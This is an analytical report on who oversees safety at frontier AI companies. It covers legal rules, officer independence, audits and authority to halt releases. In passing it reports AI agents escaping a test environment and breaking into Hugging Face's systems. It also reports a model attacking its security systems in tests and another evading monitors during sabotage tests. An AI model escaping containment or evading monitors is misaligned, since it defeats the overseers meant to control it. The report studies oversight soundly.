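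Signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. They can do this in whatever way suits their structure, but the Code includes a model arrangement, and a company that follows it is presumed to have met the commitment. The arrangement has four parts:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
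- The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risk and manage it.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or another core activity that may create systemic risk.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole system is adequate.

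These are the three lines with a board above them. The third item describes a safety officer, although the Code does not require that title. Signatories do not have to publish the person's name, and they can divide the work among several executives. The Code does set a level of seniority for the role and exclude the people with the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's own description of its officer includes neither condition.

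The Code also commits signatories to giving the people with these responsibilities suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Someone with a duty to monitor risk can do little if they cannot see the test results or lack the resources to repeat the tests.

Smaller companies need only an individual on the executive team who supports and monitors the management of systemic risk, and the model arrangement does not repeat the ban on combining this role with research or product development. That is reasonable for a company with thirty employees, where the only person who understands the model may be the one who trained it. But it leaves the conflict of interest in place at young companies, which may be under the most pressure to release something.

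### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

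SB 53 is no more specific about who should be in charge, so a developer can comply by describing a safety officer, a council or a rota of managers. The law has separate rules on internal channels for employees to report concerns about catastrophic risk, but it does not require a particular officer to run them.

But a description can become binding, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it writes that a safety officer will review every test before release, then releases a model without that review, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it could not quietly delete an important role.

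This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the officer out of the framework, because a precise account of the officer's duties creates far more ways to break the law than a sentence about "appropriate senior oversight." Companies can also keep their detailed promises in a different document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) says the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer are therefore enforceable under SB 53 only as far as the compliance document repeats them.

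New York almost went further than California. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the state legislature in June 2025, required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendments of early 2026 removed that duty and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53. On internal governance, the amended law requires developers only to describe their practices, as SB 53 does. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has stronger enforcement provisions than SB 53 in some respects, such as a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

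Such a clause had failed once before. California's earlier and more ambitious bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The clause was not the main reason for the opposition to either bill, so its failure may not reflect what lawmakers thought of it. Even so, a large American developer can comply with both state laws without telling anyone who is responsible for safety.

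### A head of research as safety officer

Suppose a large developer names its head of research as its safety officer. She understands the models better than almost anyone else, sees the test results first, and can tell a team to repeat an experiment without asking for permission. But she also decides which models to train, and her standing in the field depends on how capable they are, so she will be reviewing her own work when she judges whether they are safe enough to release.

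| Rule | Legal force | What it requires | Does the appointment satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Yes, if the company also has the other parts |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a route to compliance with a binding law | Functions at several levels, including a monitoring executive | Only as the owner of the risk, under the model arrangement |
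| SB 53 | Binding | A description | Yes, if the description is accurate |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | A description | Yes, if the description is accurate |

Under the Accord, a head of research could run the controls and also lead the team that checks them. The external auditor and the board committee might object, since both are supposed to be independent, but the Accord contains no rule they could cite. The two state laws would also allow this, as long as the company described its arrangements truthfully and followed them. The clause that New York removed would not have prevented her from holding both roles, because a head of research is senior enough to satisfy it.

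The EU Code, by contrast, gives a head of research as an example of an executive who should own systemic risk, and under its model arrangement she could not also be the executive who monitors it. The model arrangement is only one way to comply, so the company could still argue that its own arrangement meets the general commitment. Without the presumption of compliance, it would have to persuade the Commission that somebody was effectively monitoring the head of research.

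Something close to this case has already happened. In October 2024, Anthropic announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. If "CSO" in Mowshowitz's account means chief science officer, one person still held both posts in early 2026. The match is not exact, because a chief science officer does not necessarily manage the research teams, but both men came to the post from senior technical jobs at the company whose models they had to assess.

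Such an appointment does not by itself put Anthropic in breach of the Code. A signatory can call anyone its safety officer, provided that another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, has the job of monitoring the risks. That executive would be doing the second-line work despite having the less prominent title. Outsiders assessing how well the company checks its models would need to ask about that person's access and powers.

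## Independence from the people being checked

The EU Code's model arrangement gives the monitoring job to an executive with no research duties, which removes one conflict of interest. That executive may still depend on the head of research in other ways. The head of research might influence her bonus, help to choose her successor, or decide which of her findings reach the chief executive. It is easier to judge an officer's independence by looking at five things separately:

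- the reporting line: who supervises the officer and can tell her what to do
- appointment and removal: who chooses the officer, who can remove her, and on what grounds
- pay and equity: who sets her pay, and whether a launch makes her richer
- conflicts of interest: whether her other duties make her check her own work
- access to the board: whether she can speak to the directors without going through the people she checks

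An officer can be independent in some of these ways but not in others. One company could let its officer report directly to the board but pay her mostly in shares, so a delayed release costs her money. Another could pay its officer a flat salary but let the head of research dismiss her.

### The data protection officer

Among widely used posts of this kind, the data protection officer probably has the strongest legal protection, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, the GDPR has required public authorities to appoint one, along with companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on privacy law, monitors whether it complies and deals with the regulator.

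Article 38 of the GDPR covers most of the five points. An employer may not tell its data protection officer how to do the job. A hospital, for instance, can ask its officer to review a new patient database but cannot tell her what to conclude or whether to consult the regulator. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer may not dismiss or penalise her for performing her tasks, and European privacy regulators count a blocked promotion, or even the threat of one, as a penalty. She may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

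The EU's Court of Justice has examined the limits of these protections in two German cases. The first involved Leistritz, an engineering company whose data protection officer also ran its legal affairs team. In July 2018, less than six months after the officer took up the post, the company gave them notice because it was reorganising and planned to outsource both jobs. German law protects these officers more strongly than the GDPR does, allowing dismissal only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract immediately. The German courts had found that a reorganisation did not qualify. In June 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that countries may add this extra protection, as long as employers can still remove an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then held that the dismissal was invalid.

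The difference between the two laws matters because an employer that wants to dismiss an officer for causing it trouble will rarely admit that reason. Under the GDPR alone, the officer has to show that she was dismissed for doing her job, which is hard when the employer cites a reorganisation. Under the German rule, a reorganisation is not sufficient grounds to dismiss her.

The second case, about conflicts of interest, involved X-FAB Dresden, a chipmaker whose data protection officer also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in December 2017, after a regional regulator objected to him holding both posts, and repeated the removal in May 2018 as a precaution when the GDPR took effect. In February 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a conflict may exist when an officer's other duties involve deciding why and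 how the organisation processes personal data, since he would then be reviewing his own decisions. It left national courts to judge each case on its facts. The Federal Labour Court later decided that chairing the works council was normally incompatible with the post, because the council decides which employee data to request and how to use it.

This test would transfer easily to AI, and a head of research who was also the safety officer would fail it. Someone who designs a safeguard and later assesses whether it works would be harder to judge.

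The GDPR has gaps too. The employer chooses the officer and need not offer a minimum term. The ban on penalties protects her salary, but no rule covers shares or bonuses that would make her richer if the company took more risks. The "highest management level" she reports to can be the chief executive, who may have the most to gain from ignoring her. The EU sets stricter rules for its own institutions. They must appoint their data protection officers for three to five years and can dismiss them only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator.

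### OpenAI's reorganisation of 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese.

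Heidecke's work had included OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, so the people who run those tests now report to an executive who is also responsible for research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Chen wrote in a memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He said in a separate statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

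In early July, OpenAI's head of preparedness was still Dylan Scandinaro, whom it had hired from Anthropic in February. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company disbanded his team at the end of July and gave responsibility for biological risks, cyberattacks and other dangers to senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

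OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts have different people in charge of different dangers, so much of the dispute is about what counts as disbanding a team. It matters more who puts their findings together. At OpenAI this appears to be Jain, who also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

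OpenAI had closed several related teams before. It announced the Superalignment team in 2023, promising it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by August Achiam had also left, as had the company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

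These closures are easy to over-interpret. Superalignment did long-term research, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission. Of the four teams, only preparedness was mainly there to assess the risks of particular models, and its closure is the one that OpenAI disputes. Some of the work also continued elsewhere. But the history does show how little a safety leader's position is worth if the employer can reorganise the team at will. A ban on dismissing people for doing their jobs would not have prevented any of these closures. (Dismissals happen too: in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, an account they contest, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) describes.)

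### Integration or separation

The best argument for Chen's reorganisation is that it may let testers get problems fixed during training. Suppose a tester notices halfway through training that a model has started looking for ways around the limits of its test environment. If she works in the research organisation, she may be able to get the training changed that week. If she works in a separate department that reviews finished models, she may find out months later, when the company has already promised the model to customers and can only delay the launch, add a filter or accept the risk. A separate risk team's warnings can also be filed and forgotten because its members are too far from the engineers who could act on them.

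Critics of the change reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. This is partly because of the effect on the team's careers, but a second problem would exist even if everyone acted in good faith. A serious disagreement between research and safety has to go to someone above both when they have different bosses, but a shared boss can settle it herself, and the chief executive and the board may never learn of it. Glaese might settle every such case wisely, but the people above her would have no easy way to know.

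*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's earlier arrangements. The board relied on the preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group to tell it about dangerous models, but the company's leadership appointed the advisory group's members, and they had no protection against removal. The chief executive could therefore choose the people whose information was meant to help the board check him.

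Caputo's remedy borrows from independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and whose funding does not come from Congress. He would protect the members of both groups from removal, have the board ratify their appointments, and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use money that could go into products, and he doubts that it would be enough alone. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but within days he was reinstated and the board was being replaced.

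The reorganisation may also complicate OpenAI's compliance with the EU Code, because Glaese could not be the monitoring executive under the Code's model arrangement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the Code, does not identify anyone else for that role. It makes two OpenAI companies responsible for compliance and has the board of the Irish company oversee systemic risk in the EU. The heads of safety systems and preparedness are among those who may propose changes to the framework, while the legal department runs the process for updating it. The document is only a public summary, so OpenAI may have named a monitoring executive in the full version.

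Chen gives good reasons to involve safety staff early, but they do not settle who should supervise those staff. Testers could work alongside researchers from the first day of training while someone outside research set the testers' pay and heard their objections. This has drawbacks, since people with two sets of loyalties can end up trusted by neither side, and a fast-moving company has some reason to want one person in charge. OpenAI would need to show that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of giving testers a separate route to the company's leaders, and it has not published evidence either way.

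Counting delayed launches would not provide that evidence. If delays fell after the reorganisation, it might be because researchers were fixing problems earlier, or because objections were no longer getting past Glaese. The two explanations do make different predictions about what happens next:

| | If integration works | If it weakens the check |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Safety staff get more changes made | Safety staff ask for changes but get few |
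| Just before launch | Fewer objections, because the problems are fixed | Fewer objections, because staff expect to lose |
| After launch | Outsiders find fewer serious problems | Outsiders find as many as before, or more |

To fill in such a table, an investigator would need to know when safety staff first saw each model, what they asked for, and how their first recommendation differed from the one that reached the chief executive. It would also help to know what happened to the careers of people who objected. Even then, comparing several companies over the same period would be more informative than comparing OpenAI before and after July, because models are becoming more capable and problems after launch could increase under either arrangement. The nearest existing research compares banks whose risk officers report to different people.

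The public evidence so far is mixed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, says that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. This happened before the reorganisation, so the previous arrangement had not prevented a serious misjudgement.

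In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Safety concerns could evidently still delay a model, although OpenAI has not said who made the decision. More may come out in court. California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

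### How two AI posts score

The table below compares OpenAI's head of safety systems and a US federal chief AI officer with the European data protection officer. The ratings are rough judgements based on published rules, and individual officers may have more or less independence in practice.

| | Data protection officer | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Federal chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
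| Reporting line | Strong: reports to top management and takes no instructions | Weak: reports to the vice president of research and safety | Partial: must hold a senior rank, but the agency chooses the supervisor |
| Appointment and removal | Partial: protected from dismissal for doing the job, but chosen by the employer | Weak: no published protection | Weak: the agency can give the post to someone else |
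| Pay and equity | Partial: no financial penalties for doing the job, but no rule on shares | Weak: staff commonly hold equity, with no published safeguard for this post | Strong: government salary and no stake in the agency's projects |
| Conflicts of interest | Strong: no duties that involve deciding how to use data | Partial: a safety job, but under someone who also runs research | Weak: must promote AI as well as police it |
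| Access to the board | Partial: direct access to top management, which may not mean independent directors | Partial: a board committee oversees safety, but the officer has no published right to meet it alone | Partial: sits on a governance board under the deputy secretary |

The federal officer has the most financial independence. US law makes it a crime, with some exceptions, for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, and no agency pays its officer in shares. An OpenAI employee's equity may be worth far more than a year's salary, and its value depends partly on successful launches. This conflict of interest is hard to remove, because a company that paid its safety staff only in cash would struggle to recruit people who could get shares elsewhere. The company could instead let the board's pay committee set the safety officer's bonus, or withhold her shares for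 several years, until the consequences of her decisions are clearer.

A federal chief AI officer has to resolve the conflict between progress and caution alone. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems can concentrate on safety, and Glaese has to resolve the conflict. OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat better, because at least one senior person has the job of arguing for caution, even if only Glaese hears the argument.

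OpenAI's rating for board access depends on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees decisions under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it has a duty to the foundation's mission rather than to investors. However, Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors ran businesses that were significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are all part-time, and there was no public evidence that it had its own staff. An officer who took an objection to this committee would reach people with formal power over the company, but many of them would also have reasons to want it to do well commercially.

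OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which reduces the overlap between the two boards. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, and has agreed to stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. His recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it means the centre can no longer use one of its most experienced people for its main task.

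### Who the testing centre really answers to

Christiano advises the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests outside companies' models and does not check how its own agency uses AI, so it does not provide internal oversight. But its recent history shows how far an official reporting line can differ from the real one.

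The centre is formally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency within the Commerce Department. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks as of June 2025 included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

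The White House had already been directing the centre in other ways. In April, within days of a former Anthropic researcher's appointment as director, it asked him to resign. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Six months earlier, the commerce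 secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

In the summer of 2026, the centre's organisation chart made it look more independent of the White House than it was. The director's removal and the halt to publication were better evidence of who was in charge. An outsider assessing how independent a company's safety officer is could look for similar evidence, such as who decides which of her findings are shared outside the team and why her predecessor left.

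The White House has a strong interest in the centre's test results because it wants American companies to lead in AI, although the models being tested are not its own. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The argument for moving OpenAI's safety teams into research involves a similar trade-off between greater influence on decisions and less freedom to disagree.

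OpenAI has urged the government to preserve and fund the centre, even though it tests OpenAI's models. A developer may support the centre because it is too lenient, or because it prefers technical experts in a civilian agency to security officials who could delay a release in secret.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor with access to a company's files and staff can see informal reporting lines that its directors cannot easily see. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier AI company might create a team of such auditors. The head of audit would propose what to examine over roughly the next year, and the board would approve the plan. Management could not then keep the auditors away from a sensitive subject without the board finding out. The paper distinguishes three levels at which the auditors could work.

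| Level | What auditors examine | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its filters withstand attack | Goes directly to the source of the danger | Expensive, likely to slow releases, and soon out of date |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and the response to incidents | Can use established methods from IT security | Cannot measure how dangerous the model is or whether the company should have released it |
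| Governance | Who makes decisions, how objections reach them, and whether the company keeps its published commitments | Cheapest, and stays valid the longest | May find good procedures where the technical controls are failing |

Governance audits are the most useful for checking independence. An auditor at a company like OpenAI could take its last five releases, interview the testers, and compare their first drafts with the reports the chief executive received. If serious warnings regularly became milder as they passed through the research organisation, the auditor could show the board where it happened. Such audits would also provide much of the evidence that the argument about integration lacks.

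However, good paperwork can hide bad practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but hackers got in through a known vulnerability it had left unpatched. An audit of governance alone might have found little wrong. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the three levels, although that costs the most.

The company also has to decide who should do the auditing. Its own employees know the organisation well and can examine secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may object that the company is checking its own work. Employees who have just moved from a safety team may be auditing controls they worked on themselves, so they would need a waiting period first. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it would need access to very sensitive information and may hesitate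 to criticise a client to which it also sells consulting.

Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The head can keep the most sensitive material in-house and let the specialists check the rest. Secrecy still limits what outside specialists can confirm. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence directly.

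Audits are harder to time at an AI company than at a bank. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate a company would release about three models between audits, and Chen's memo suggests that OpenAI's releases have since sped up. Auditors can complete a more limited review in six to eight weeks, but that is still around half the time between releases. Software can monitor some controls continuously, at considerable expense, but is less likely to detect that a tester has stopped raising objections. More frequent audits also take safety staff away from testing models, because they have to find documents and sit through interviews.

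Reporting lines and decision procedures change slowly, so annual audits suit them, with an extra review after a reorganisation or a serious incident. The events at OpenAI in July 2026 would have justified two extra reviews under this rule.

An auditor is also only as independent as the directors who receive her reports. At OpenAI she could report to the company's own audit and risk committee, which would be conventional, or to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation's committee would suit safety audits better because it has a duty to the mission, and its part-time members would gain someone to investigate on their behalf. But the two boards would still overlap, and an auditor would still usually discover that managers had ignored the safety officer's warning only after the model was in use.

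## Authority to delay or stop an AI system

An independent officer with direct access to the board can still lose every argument. How much her warnings matter also depends on her authority, which can range from giving an opinion to holding a final veto.

| Degree of authority | What the officer can do | How the project can still go ahead | Posts close to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | Managers hear the opinion and carry on | The independent reviewer of a US agency's high-impact AI |
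| To require an answer | Make a recommendation that someone senior must accept or reject | The senior person rejects it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| To delay | Hold up the work until a deadline passes or someone meets a condition | Managers wait or meet the condition | OpenAI staff who respond to alerts about a model's behaviour |
| To block unless overruled | Stop the work indefinitely | A superior overrules the officer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; a federal chief AI officer who refuses a waiver |
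| To block finally | Stop the work, with no appeal to management | The officer relents, or someone replaces her | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

More formal authority does not always give an officer more influence, because she may rarely dare to use a final veto but can ask for a written answer every week.

An officer's power also depends on when it applies. A developer can stop a model during training, before its own staff use it, before release, or after customers have it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in. An officer who must approve work before it proceeds can delay a launch just by asking for more evidence. If work continues until she objects, even a full veto will not stop a project she has not heard about.

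### Joint decisions at Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic tied decisions about its models to capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Staff tested each notably more capable model and reported on whether it was safely below the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision together. If the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed and adopt stronger safeguards. The same two people decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need permission from either.

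If the company could not provide the safeguards in time, the two could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from customers or, if it could not prevent the model's theft, delete its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until it had the necessary security.

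The officer could make some decisions alone, such as ordering a full assessment of a model that would otherwise not have had one, or limiting further training of a model just below a threshold.

The policy required the officer and the chief executive to decide jointly but had no rule for breaking a tie. Read literally, it gave each a veto over the other. But it did not protect the officer from removal, so the chief executive could overcome the officer's veto by replacing the officer.

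The current version keeps the joint decision but gives the Trust a larger role.

| | Version 2.2 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approved training and release decisions, based on tests of capabilities and safeguards | Approves development and release decisions, based on the company's risk assessments |
| Chief executive | Decided with the officer whether a model was below the thresholds and whether its safeguards were adequate | Decides with the officer whether the Risk Report is adequate and what it means for the company's plans |
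| Board of directors | Learned of a decision to go ahead before the company acted on it; approved policy changes | Receives the Risk Report and the decision; approves policy changes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learned of decisions at the same time as the board; advised on policy changes | Also receives regular briefings, can request an external review, and approves the choice of reviewers |

The Trust gained the powers listed in the last row in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. When the company introduced external reviews that February, it planned to appoint the reviewers itself, and none of its models yet required a review. The trustees can now request a review even when none is required, and can reject a reviewer they consider too friendly to the company. The reviewers see the Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

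The trustees can request a review and require an answer. They cannot stop a release by doing so, and the results may arrive after the model is in use. But the trustees also help choose the directors, who can replace the chief executive, so management has a reason to take a bad review seriously.

The rules on stopping changed more. Version 2.2 consisted largely of if-then commitments, which required the company to add safeguards or stop if a model reached a certain level. In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) separates the steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not firm commitments, and will grade its own progress on them. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate.

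An officer who wants a pause under an if-then rule only has to show that the condition has been met. Where the company has discretion, the officer must also persuade the chief executive that the pause is worthwhile, which is much harder when a competitor is about to release something.

Anthropic has reasonable grounds for the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, and more thorough laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish. The company also doubts that it could provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". A company that cannot satisfy its own rule must either stop indefinitely or rewrite the rule,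 and most would rewrite it.

Version 2.2 also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats in question did not justify protection against such people, and the timing does not show that it was wrong. But a developer can also get past an officer's objection by changing the standard. Under both versions the board has to approve such changes, so an officer who expects one needs to be able to reach the directors.

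A company can still decide to pause when no rule requires it to. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training. Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI.

### Who can halt a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can require an answer from the company's leaders, but a recommendation that they reject does not stop anything.

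The board's Safety and Security Committee also started out as an adviser. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 the committee gained the authority to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and that Altman left it. Its position strengthened in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for concessions. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* sets out Delaware's terms. The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' interests. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw concessions made to state officials than to edit a voluntary framework.

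Management therefore cannot overrule the committee, although the foundation's board could presumably change its membership. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, told an interviewer in late 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Fortune (2025) reported that he would not say whether it had ever had to halt one. According to Not For Private Gain, he later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back.

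Those two requests are better evidence than the wording of the committee's powers, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which models they concerned and why the committee made them. A company that always agrees to its committee's requests may be taking the committee seriously, or the committee may ask only for delays that managers would accept anyway. Kolter also testified that the committee had often held up models by asking for more data before its final review. These informal delays may matter more than the veto because they do not require an open confrontation.

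The committee's power before a model is ready for release is less clear. It oversees how OpenAI develops models, but the Delaware terms mention halting only in connection with releases. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could stop a training run.

### The 2026 pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

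OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August without giving exact dates. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* that the pause covered "much of its model development", but OpenAI described pausing only one kind of training on certain models.

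The company's second reason for caution was that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, as it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

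OpenAI did not identify who made these decisions. Its announcements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may well have reviewed Astra and cleared it, but the announcements contain no record of a review, vote or conditions. The model's release shows only that the committee did not stop it, which could also have happened if the committee had received too little information to object.

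It matters who decided, because reasonable people could have disagreed about whether to approve the release or ask for another month. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Six days after the release, the company added to the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

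The people who approved Astra also lacked a fixed standard. OpenAI had intended to update its framework before any model became Critical, and the April 2025 version did not specify the safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain found that the company had rated Astra Critical without making the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was in progress. OpenAI was therefore setting the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. This favors whoever makes the final decision, because an officer cannot point to an agreed requirement that the company has failed to meet.

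One change at OpenAI gives ordinary staff more authority. Its monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Before the break-in, responders had let suspicious activity continue. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The rule will work only if managers do not punish staff for pausing runs that turn out to be harmless.

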